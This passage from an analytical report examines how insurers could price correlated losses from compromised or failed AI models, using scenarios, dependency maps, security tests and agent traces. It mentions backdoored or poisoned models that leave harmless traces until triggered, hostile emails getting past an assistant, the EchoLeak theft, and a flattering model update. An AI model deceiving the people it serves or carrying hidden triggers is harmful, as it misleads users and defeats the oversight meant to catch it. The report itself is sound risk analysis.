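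Silent corruption also leaves more to clean up than an outage, after which the retailer resumes work. If the retailer sends 300 replies a day and the model was corrupted for 60 days, staff have to check 18,000 replies to find the wrong ones. At two minutes each, this takes 600 hours, which at $30 an hour costs $18,000, more than the attacker stole. Software could narrow the search if it only had to compare account numbers, but not if the fault might be anywhere in the text.

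### Several models, backup providers, fast patches and different uses

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure at one provider might not reach all its customers. Providers offer several families of models, such as fast, cheap models and slower reasoning models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most developers of AI applications also keep a backup provider.

The Fable 5 case supports the point about model families, at least when a model is withdrawn. Protection against an attack is less certain, because models from the same provider may share training data, and the same staff and systems may release them. An intruder who could approve a false release of one model might be able to do so for the others.

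Trout and colleagues cite no evidence that most developers have a backup ready. The closest figure is from Wang and colleagues, who found that 81% of large companies use or are testing three or more model families. But they attribute this to different models suiting different jobs. Companies tend to use OpenAI's models for customer support and internal search, and Anthropic's for programming and data analysis. A company that uses three providers this way may have no backup for any of them. It is exposed to failures at all three, although each would stop only part of its work.

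A backup model also has to work when a firm needs it. Developers write instructions and tests around the behaviour of one model, and a different model may format an answer differently or handle a refund rule less well. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising. No public survey seems to show how many firms have switched off their main model as a test, but the share is probably low, since most organisations haven't rehearsed their response to an AI incident. A firm could usefully test its backup by sending it an hour of real work and recording how many tasks it finished, how many it got wrong and who had to approve the switch.

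Even a backup that passes this test could fail if everyone needs a backup at once. If Anthropic's 40% share of spending moved to OpenAI and Google in proportion to their size, those two would handle 83% more work. Spending is only a rough guide to computing load, but few services have that much spare capacity. Trout and colleagues note that current arrangements, such as request limits and switches to smaller models, protect individual organisations and weren't designed for a failure across the whole market. They suggest shared rules for rerouting work so that one provider's failure doesn't overload the next.

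A backup provider does little against silent corruption, because nobody knows to switch to it. A second provider could still help by checking important actions. The retailer could have another company's model read the same payment policy, and hold any reply where the two models gave different account numbers. This would catch a corrupted model but not an intruder who had edited the policy itself, and the retailer would have to pay for both models.

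Fast patching reduces the risk, because a provider can fix a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas thousands of firms have to install a firewall patch themselves. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which leaves less time for hidden flaws to build up. But a bad update can also reach every customer at once, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed. A new model may also inherit a backdoor if the provider trains it on the same poisoned data.

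Differences in how firms use models may be the strongest protection at present. In the survey by Tully and colleagues, only 16% of large companies' deployments were agents that plan, act and adjust to the results. Most followed a fixed series of steps around one request to a model. If that share held for the 200 firms in the example, a corrupted model could act on its own at only about 32 of them. At the others, it would have to mislead a person or a simple program with a narrow job. But the survey is a year old, and the share of agents has very likely grown.

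If half of the 200 firms escaped because they had working backups or used the model for something harmless, the one-in-200-year loss would fall from about $208 million to $108 million, still more than five times the figure for independent losses. The risk would be close to an ordinary one only if such factors protected nearly all the firms or greatly reduced each firm's loss.

### Health care, finance, software, public services and industry

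The CrowdStrike losses fell unevenly across sectors. Parametrix put them at about $1.9 billion for large American health care companies and $1.15 billion for banks, together more than half of the total. Losses from a failed model would have their own pattern, depending on what each sector connects the model to. The entries below are judgements about typical uses, because nobody has published losses from a corrupted model by sector.

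| Sector | What a model can often reach | Likely loss from a corrupted model | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Patient records, clinical notes, billing | Errors in care, privacy claims | Good for notes, but slow |
| Finance | Accounts, payment instructions, fraud checks | Stolen or misdirected money | Limited at normal volumes |
| Software | Source code, passwords, release systems | Flaws passed on to customers | Good, though slower |
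| Public services | Case files, benefits, letters to citizens | Wrong decisions, delays, leaked data | Possible, with growing backlogs |
| Industry | Designs, orders, maintenance instructions | Stopped production, occasionally injury | Often good, since machines have separate controls |

The most common AI products in health care are scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Tully and colleagues estimate that health care companies spent about $600 million on them in 2025. They say doctors spend about an hour on notes for every five hours of care, and that a good scribe cuts this by more than half. If a scribe saves half an hour, an outage raises the total time for five hours of care and the notes from 5.5 hours to 6, or by about 9%. A clinic can cope with that for a day. A corrupted scribe that left out a drug allergy would be far more dangerous, and the mistake might stay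 in the record until another doctor relied on it.

Banks can lose money faster than any other sector considered here, but they are also well prepared to notice losses. They check that their accounts balance, limit the size of transfers and hold unusual payments for review, and these controls work whether the bad instruction came from a thief, a clerk or a model. Fraud detection is a weaker point, because if a corrupted model approved transactions it should have stopped, the bank might blame a new kind of fraud instead of the model.

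Software companies would suffer little from an outage, since programmers can still write code by hand. But a corrupted model could add the same subtle flaw to thousands of programs, and firms that had never used the model would then install those programs. Half of developers use AI coding tools every day, according to Tully and colleagues, who estimate that Anthropic's models account for 54% of spending on models for coding. Laux and colleagues warn of a similar risk even without an attacker, because AI-written software may come to rely on the same few code libraries. Reviewers and automated tests would catch some of these flaws, but a firm that replaced the model would still have to find the rest in its code.

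For public services, insured losses are a poor measure of harm. Many governments pay for their own losses, so a corrupted model that wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims might never appear in an insurer's accounts. The people affected can't switch to another provider. Staff can go back to phones and paper, but an office that has cut its workforce because of AI may not have enough people to do so.

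In industry, language models mostly help with documents and planning, while separate systems stop a machine that overheats or moves too far. The chance of an event injuring people at many sites is therefore small now, but it would grow if firms let agents change machine settings directly.

Spreading policies across sectors reduces the size of the loss at each firm more reliably than it reduces the number of firms affected. Firms in different sectors often use models for the same tasks. A bank and a hospital may both use Anthropic's models for programming and OpenAI's for answering customers, so a problem at one provider would affect the same department in both. Service companies can also bring the same model into different sectors. Anthropic has announced that DXC, a large technology contractor, will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. An insurer could treat a bank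 and an airline as unrelated risks without knowing that the same contractor had connected the same model to both.

### What insurers would need to know about dependence

Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks basic facts such as the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers, the same few clouds, and the same data sources and tools. Insurers would also need to know which agents interact with one another, because a failure could spread through those connections too.

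A list of providers wouldn't show what each firm uses a model for. For each important task, an insurer would want to know the model version, the cloud, the connectors, the actions the model can take without approval and the date of the last successful switch to a backup. It could then estimate the cost of losing or corrupting any component by adding up, over all its policyholders,

chance that the firm relies on the component × chance that its backup fails × loss before the firm stops using it

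If 200 firms all rely on one model, each backup has a 50% chance of failing, and each firm without a working backup loses $1 million, the expected loss when the model fails is $100 million. The insurer should calculate this separately for outages and for corruption, because with corruption the backup may never start and the loss depends on how long the fault stays hidden.

Firms can't supply all of this information. They often don't know which model a vendor uses, and employees buy some tools without telling them. Tully and colleagues estimate that purchases led by individual users, including those on personal credit cards, may make up close to 40% of spending on AI applications. Vendors would have to disclose their suppliers, and providers would have to report how much of their business runs through each vendor and cloud. A single insurer would still see only its own customers, so Trout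 and colleagues want the body that governs Lloyd's to track this exposure across its whole market.

Data from two events in June 2026 could already answer part of the question. Anthropic knows how many business customers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and how many switched to another of its models within an hour or a day. It also knows how many requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 failed after it retired those models, and how long customers kept sending such requests. Firms that took a week to notice a planned retirement would probably not manage a sudden switch. Insurers could ask the same customers what the interruption cost and whether their backup worked.

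If most firms switched to an alternative within hours of a provider outage and lost little, the outage would look like an ordinary cyber loss. Records of outages wouldn't show how long a corrupted model could go unnoticed. To measure that, a group of firms could let testers insert harmless errors into some of their models' answers without telling the staff who use them, and record how many days pass before someone reports a problem.

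## Whether the losses can be priced without a claims history

An insurer that knew which customers relied on each model would still need to know how often attackers compromise models and how much each compromise costs. Insurers normally estimate both from past claims, but there are hardly any claims for compromised models, and the few that may exist are hard to find.

### Why so few claims are on record

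The claims history is missing partly because firms haven't used language models for long. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and agents that can move money are newer still. Liability claims can also take years, because a customer has to discover the harm, sue and settle before the insurer knows the cost. Allianz's *AI Risk* notes that losses have tended to lag behind the adoption of a new technology.

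Insurers also record some losses involving AI under cyber, directors' and officers' liability, product liability or crime, Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026. By claims alone, AI wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), although it came second in Allianz's 2026 survey of the risks that worry businesses. Most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims, according to Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026).

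If the furniture retailer's assistant leaked its customer list, a claims handler would probably record a data breach. Anyone who later wanted to count AI losses would have to reread the file, which might not mention the assistant. Sometimes even the victim doesn't know that AI was involved, because an employee used a public AI tool without approval.

Hinton describes an Allianz case in which a cyber-related outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform. The retailer ran AI on the platform for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. The AI hadn't caused the outage, but without it the distribution centres had to use paper, and staff picked the wrong products. An ordinary claims record would show only the outage, although Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, says dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

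Daum calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. Allianz sells insurance, so it has a reason to expect large losses beyond those confirmed, and some losses may go unrecorded because they are small. Its published examples also provide little evidence about compromised models. They include a truck crash blamed on a driver-assistance system and shareholders' lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI, neither of which involved an attacker.

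Public incident databases don't make up for the missing claims history. Hinton reports that RAND examined 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database and that 599 of them (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. The other 114 included mistakes, bias and attacks. Such databases also miss attacks that never reach the news.

Even a few dozen well-labelled claims could give a poor estimate of severity. Allianz says an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that reaches theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim contains early. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $10,000 and the other costs $10 million, the true average is about $110,000. But an insurer with only 20 claims would have an 82% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, in which case it would estimate the average at $10,000.

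### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose an insurer has sold 500 policy-years of cover, for example 250 policies for two years each, and has had no claims from a compromised model. If each policy has the same chance *p* of a claim in a year, and the policies are independent, the chance of seeing no claims is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't make very surprising:

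(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

This is the 95% upper bound. A quick way to get it is to divide 3 by the number of quiet policy-years.

The 0.6% is an upper limit, so the true rate could be a tenth of that, or almost zero. If an average claim costs $400,000, the expected loss per policy could be up to about $2,400 a year. An insurer that charged for the upper limit might lose its customers to one that assumed $200, and neither could tell from the record which of them was right. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 policy-years without a claim.

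The calculation also assumes that the insurer would have recognised any such claim it received. If it files half of these claims under another heading, the bound doubles to 1.2%, and if it recognises only one in five, the bound rises to 3%.

The method doesn't work for an event that hits all customers together. Suppose every policyholder uses one provider's model, and three years have passed without anyone compromising it. Each year is a single trial, whether the insurer sold 10 policies or 10,000. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of three years without one is e⁻³ʳ, which is 5% when *r* is about 1. So the record can't rule out an average of one event a year, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one in a given year.

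An analyst who treated 10,000 policies over three years as 30,000 independent policy-years would get an upper bound of 0.01% a year, which is 10,000 times too low. The insurer would need about 300 years without a shared event to show with the same confidence that such events happen less than once a century.

Counting several providers helps a little. Three years without an event at three similar providers make nine provider-years, which lowers the upper bound to about one event every three years at each provider. But this applies only if the providers fail independently, and it still allows one event a year across the three. An insurer whose customers are divided among them loses less in each event but has no better idea of how often to expect one.

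### Why a good record goes out of date

Past claims help insurers price future losses only if next year resembles the years that produced those claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, and its results changed greatly during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

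Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

AISI's test shows that attackers could soon have abilities that none had during most of the period covered by any insurer's records. It doesn't show how often a criminal using the public versions of the models would succeed against a real company, because AISI had switched off the safeguards and nobody was defending the network. The test involved attacking a network, not a model, but a provider's weights and release system are on a network too.

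AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a one-year policy, the length of tasks a model can complete would grow almost threefold at the eight-month rate and almost sixfold at the 4.7-month rate. Losses needn't grow as quickly, since defenders can use the same models and the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks.

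Criminals may get these abilities after some delay, because the most capable models are closed and their providers monitor them. AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. It later found smaller gaps, but warned that these don't show whether downloadable models will match the large jumps of spring 2026.

If attacks are becoming more frequent, a record without claims gives a weaker upper bound on the current rate, because the early years are less informative about the present. Suppose the insurer's 500 policy-years are spread evenly over three years and the rate of attack doubles each year. The upper bound is then about 1% for the most recent year and about 2% for the coming year, which is more than three times the 0.6% given by the simple calculation that assumes a constant rate.

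Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers' usual approach of offering a little cover and expanding it as the data improve won't work for AI agents, because actuaries' models will always be out of date. This may be too strong, since cyber insurers also had to cope with a sudden surge in ransomware, and they can change their prices and terms at each yearly renewal. Insurers would have trouble if the risk grew severalfold within a single policy year, or if the first serious claim were also the largest.

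### The case that insurers can manage anyway

Insurers have sold cover for new risks before they had good records. Zhu points out that cyber insurance matured before extensive claims data existed, with the help of scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also started with small amounts of express cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

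That is good evidence that a market can grow without much data, but weaker evidence that insurers have priced the worst events correctly, since a market can be profitable for years before a catastrophe tests its prices. Allen adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

Insurers have several substitutes for claims data. The entries below are judgements about what each can contribute to the three quantities an insurer needs.

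| Method | Frequency | Severity | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scenarios | Mostly a guess | Useful | Useful if the insurer knows who depends on what |
| Exposure and dependency mapping | No help | Some help, if it records what each model can do | The best source |
| Security tests | Can rank one deployment against another | Shows what an attacker could reach | Some help, if testers try one attack on many deployments |
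| Bayesian updating | Combines the other evidence | Combines the other evidence | Little help while shared events are rare |
| Records of agents' actions | Useful for mistakes in a narrow job | Useful, with assumed costs | No help |

### Scenarios and maps of dependence

Experts build a scenario by describing one event in detail and estimating what it would cost. Suppose intruders alter a provider's model for 30 days. An insurer with 1,000 policies estimates that 150 of its customers use the model for payments or private data, and that each would lose $300,000, for a total of $45 million.

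The experts can check most of this against contracts, payment limits and the cost of similar frauds, but they have nothing comparable for the frequency. They could easily defend a guess of once in 50 years, which would add $900 a year to the expected loss on each policy, or once in 500 years, which would add $90.

The scenario is useful even if the insurer doesn't know how often the event will happen. If the insurer can afford to lose only $20 million, it can limit what it pays for this kind of event to about $130,000 a policy. It would then survive the event even if it had charged the wrong price.

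The American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout and colleagues want the US Federal Insurance Office to do this through the existing terrorism programme, and British regulators and the body that governs Lloyd's to do something similar. Terrorism is a good comparison because terrorists, like hackers, choose their targets and respond to defences. But an insurer can look up which of its insured buildings stand in the street where it imagines a bomb, and it has no similar list of the policyholders a corrupted model would affect.

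Scenarios mislead when experts consider only the events that come easily to mind. A panel in 2025 might well have left out a government order that took a leading model offline within hours, as happened to Fable 5. If many insurers then buy scenarios from the same modelling company, they will all overlook the same events.

A map of dependence, which records who uses which model and what for, would supply the missing list. Outside scans can supply part of it, but CyberCube's objection applies because a scan may show which model a firm uses but not what for. Suppose a scan finds that 300 policyholders use one provider. If 270 of them only draft advertisements and would lose $10,000 each, while 30 approve payments and would lose $1 million each, a failure would cost $32.7 million. An insurer that assumed they all drafted advertisements would expect $3 million, and one that assumed they all approved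 payments would expect $300 million.

Allen treats this kind of ignorance as the main obstacle to insuring AI, and wants governments to license independent organisations to check what customers tell their insurers. Underwriters seem too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a different survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

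A good map can also be falsely reassuring, because it shows how far a failure could spread but not how likely one is. It starts to become outdated as soon as a vendor changes models.

### Security tests and Bayesian updating

Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". An insurer would hire people to attack a customer's agent and charge less if the agent resisted. The insurer can repeat the tests after every update without waiting for anyone to lose money, which is a large advantage over claims in a field that changes this quickly.

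But a test measures only one part of the frequency:

claims per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt works × chance that a success leads to a claim

Suppose testers find that 1 hostile email in 100 gets past the retailer's assistant. If the retailer faces 20 serious attempts a year and 1 success in 10 leads to a claim, it should expect 0.02 claims a year, or one every 50 years. With 200 attempts a year, it should expect one every 5 years. The insurer can't learn from the test which estimate is closer, because the number of attempts depends on the attackers.

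The scores are more useful for comparing customers. If another retailer's assistant lets through only 1 email in 1,000, and both shops attract similar attackers, that retailer should have about a tenth as many claims, whatever the number of attempts. The insurer could then offer it a discount even if it was unsure of the base price. The comparison fails if one retailer has tuned its assistant to pass the insurer's test, or if attackers respond to better defences by trying harder. A test that sends hostile emails also won't find a backdoor. Zhu similarly thinks the safety tests that AI companies publish help insurers understand how losses arise but aren't loss experience.

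Bayesian updating is a standard way to combine an expert's estimate with whatever record exists. The actuary expresses the estimate as if it were earlier experience, then adds the real experience to it:

new estimate = (assumed claims + observed claims) ÷ (assumed policy-years + observed policy-years)

Suppose scenarios and tests suggest a rate of 2% a year. An actuary with little confidence in this might treat it as 2 claims in 100 policy-years. After 500 real policy-years without a claim, the estimate would fall to 2 ÷ 600, or 0.33%. A more confident actuary might treat it as 20 claims in 1,000 policy-years, and the estimate would fall only to 20 ÷ 1,500, or 1.33%. From the same starting rate and record, the second actuary would charge four times as much as the first. After another 5,000 claim-free policy-years, both estimates would be below 0.4%, so the gap between them narrows in percentage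 points as the record grows.

For a shared event, the record grows by only one year at a time. If the actuary starts from an expert's assumption of one event in 50 years, three years without an event change the estimate only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 53. The price then rests almost entirely on the expert's opinion, although the calculation may make it look measured. The actuary should also give older years less weight if attacks are becoming easier. If the expert chose 2% because there had been no claims so far, the actuary should not count those claim-free years again.

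### Pricing from records of what agents do

Agents leave detailed logs, which record many more events than claims do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance from these logs, which they call traces. They price each task an agent performs for a particular customer instead of setting one price for a product, because the same model can be harmless when it reads test files and expensive when it handles a company's payments.

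Their method has three steps:

1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Fixed rules score each action on whether it can be undone, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for whether an action can be undone multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
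3. A formula combines the average score with the worst scores and converts the result into a chance of a claim. It then adds the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

The expected claim for one task is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of the insured part of the loss

where *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent, and *ρ* is the share that the customer keeps. The insured part is what remains after the deductible, up to the policy limit. As an invented example, take a task with a 0.5% chance of a $60,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible, a *v* of 0.9 and a *ρ* of 10%. The expected claim is 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000, or about $200.

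Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer. Charging everyone the same price gave an average error of $17,700 a task, and pricing from traces cut it to $569. These aren't realistic premiums, as few firms would accept an error of $17,700 on a single task. The comparison also favours the new method. They had no real claims to check it against, so the losses it had to predict came from rules like the ones it uses to set prices.

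They also used 1,000 records of real agents doing programming work to estimate how much an insurer could save by stopping risky actions for review before they happened. Reviewing tasks when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the check reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%. This meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks, whereas a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% for the same result. Better prices alone left the worst losses unchanged, since a premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it. The actions in this test were real, but the dollar values again came from the rules.

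The rules seem reasonable. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 sample labels without changes, and the dollar amounts have some basis in 31 public cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't confirm the size of the losses, and they offer the results as a way to compare policies, not as rates to charge. The risk score is a modest predictor. It scored 0.637 at ranking 5,000 programming runs by how dangerous they were, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.676, but Xu and colleagues preferred the simpler score because customers and claims handlers can inspect it.

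The method applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and comparable past records. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of features the insurer must consider. A refund assistant that can take six kinds of action might produce enough records within months. Xu and colleagues consider an agent with no limit on its actions uninsurable by this method.

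Pricing from traces has more basic problems when the model is compromised. If someone changed the bank details in the retailer's policy, the assistant's trace would look normal, and so would its price. A theft like EchoLeak, in which Copilot only read files and wrote an answer, could also be missed because reading scores zero. A backdoored model would leave harmless traces until someone used the trigger, so a long record of good behaviour would lower its premium while the backdoor remained.

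The proof also assumes that tasks are independent, which a shared compromise would violate, and Xu and colleagues deal with this case separately. If a shared failure has a yearly chance *q* and raises the average loss per policy by *G*, the standard deviation of that average is at least G × √(q(1 − q)), however many policies the insurer sells. With a 1% chance and an extra loss of $100,000, that minimum is almost $10,000 a policy. In the simulations, even with a heavy extra charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and costs only about 80% of the time, and fewer customers bought the cover. Xu and colleagues therefore leave shared failures to policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance or the government.

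### What the nuclear precedent shows

American insurers began covering commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, with almost no accidents to learn from. This makes nuclear power the most appealing precedent for insuring AI. Allen recommends that Congress prepare a scheme like the nuclear one for catastrophic AI losses, but introduce it in stages.

The nuclear scheme shows that insurers can cover a risk they can't price well if someone limits their share of it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay only the first part of a large loss, so they needed to know how much they could afford to lose and could leave others to estimate the chance of the worst accident. The scheme doesn't show that anyone estimated that chance correctly. The government's modest profit from the scheme is weak evidence that anyone did, for the same reason that three quiet years are.

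Nuclear insurers had better ways to learn. The United States has more than 90 working reactors, and an accident at one seldom makes an accident at another more likely. Three years without an accident therefore provide at least 270 reactor-years of evidence, which puts an upper bound of about 1.1% on each reactor's yearly accident rate. Three years without an incident at three AI providers give an upper bound of about 33% for each provider. A reactor also runs for decades with much the same design, so old experience stays relevant, while a provider may retire a model within a year or so of releasing it.

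The nuclear scheme also depends on knowing who is responsible. A reactor stands in one place, and the law directs claims to its operator, who must have insurance to run it. With a corrupted model, the parties might argue for years about whether the loss began with the provider, the vendor or the deployer. An AI scheme could also assign responsibility by law, for example by making providers responsible for any loss that began with altered weights, but victims would still have to prove that the weights had changed.

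The nuclear industry's method of sharing costs would only partly suit model providers. Reactor operators can pay for one another's accidents because one accident leaves the other plants' finances mostly intact. Model providers could do the same if an intruder corrupted one provider's model and the others kept earning money. The method would work badly for an attack that hit several providers at once or made customers stop trusting all of them. Allen says that the failure of a widely used model resembles terrorism or a pandemic more than an ordinary accident, which suggests that the government might have to start covering losses at a lower amount than it does for nuclear power.

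### Whether shared databases would help

Allen, like Trout and colleagues, wants better records of AI incidents and suggests that NIST collect voluntary reports, as NASA does for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers tell NASA about mistakes and near misses, including ones that nobody else would have known about. Allen calls a database of AI incident reports the cheapest of four recommendations and says the other three depend on it, because it would supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are.

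Trout and colleagues would go further, with governments requiring disclosure of severe incidents and insurers pooling their private records with public ones in a shared database. They also want insurers to require a structured technical report before paying a major claim, which would make it easier to tell whether a corrupted model or an edited document caused the loss. Their precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply.

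Voluntary reports are a good way to learn how things go wrong, but they can't establish how often. If NIST received 50 reports of hijacked assistants, an insurer would still need to know how many assistants were in use and what share of victims had reported. Existing counts have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz. The count grew by 48% in 2025, but Trout and colleagues say that business spending on the leading AI models grew by more than 300% that year. On those figures, incidents per dollar fell by more than 60%. That doesn't show that AI became safer, since the incidents include harms of every kind and may have little to do with business spending.

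Pooled insurance claims would be more useful because insurers know how many policies they have sold. If ten insurers used the same labels and each had 500 policy-years without a claim, pooling could lower the upper bound on the annual rate of independent losses from 0.6% to 0.06%. It could also help them spot a shared failure sooner. One insurer might dismiss three strange payments, but 30 across ten insurers, all involving the same model version, would be a reason to call the provider. Insurers usually guard their claims data because it gives them an advantage over rivals. Trout and colleagues think this advantage will fade quickly in AI, which should leave insurers with less to lose by sharing.

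Pooling doesn't add calendar years, however, so a database of every policy in the world would still contain only three years of experience with a shared failure. To learn about such failures faster, insurers would need reports of attacks that almost succeeded. Suppose the large providers together reported six intrusions a year that reached the last control on a release system, and tests showed that this control fails 1 time in 50. The expected rate would be 6 ÷ 50, or about one successful attack every eight years. That estimate is rough but far more informative than a bound of one a year.

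Providers would have to report intrusions that their customers never noticed, which few companies do willingly. NASA's system works partly because it keeps reporters' names confidential and gives them some protection from penalties. But there are only a few large providers, and a report might identify one even with its name removed. Insurers also need to know the model and version to work out who was exposed, so a report detailed enough to help them would probably identify the provider. Mandatory reports to a regulator, which could pass combined figures to insurers, would avoid some of this problem.
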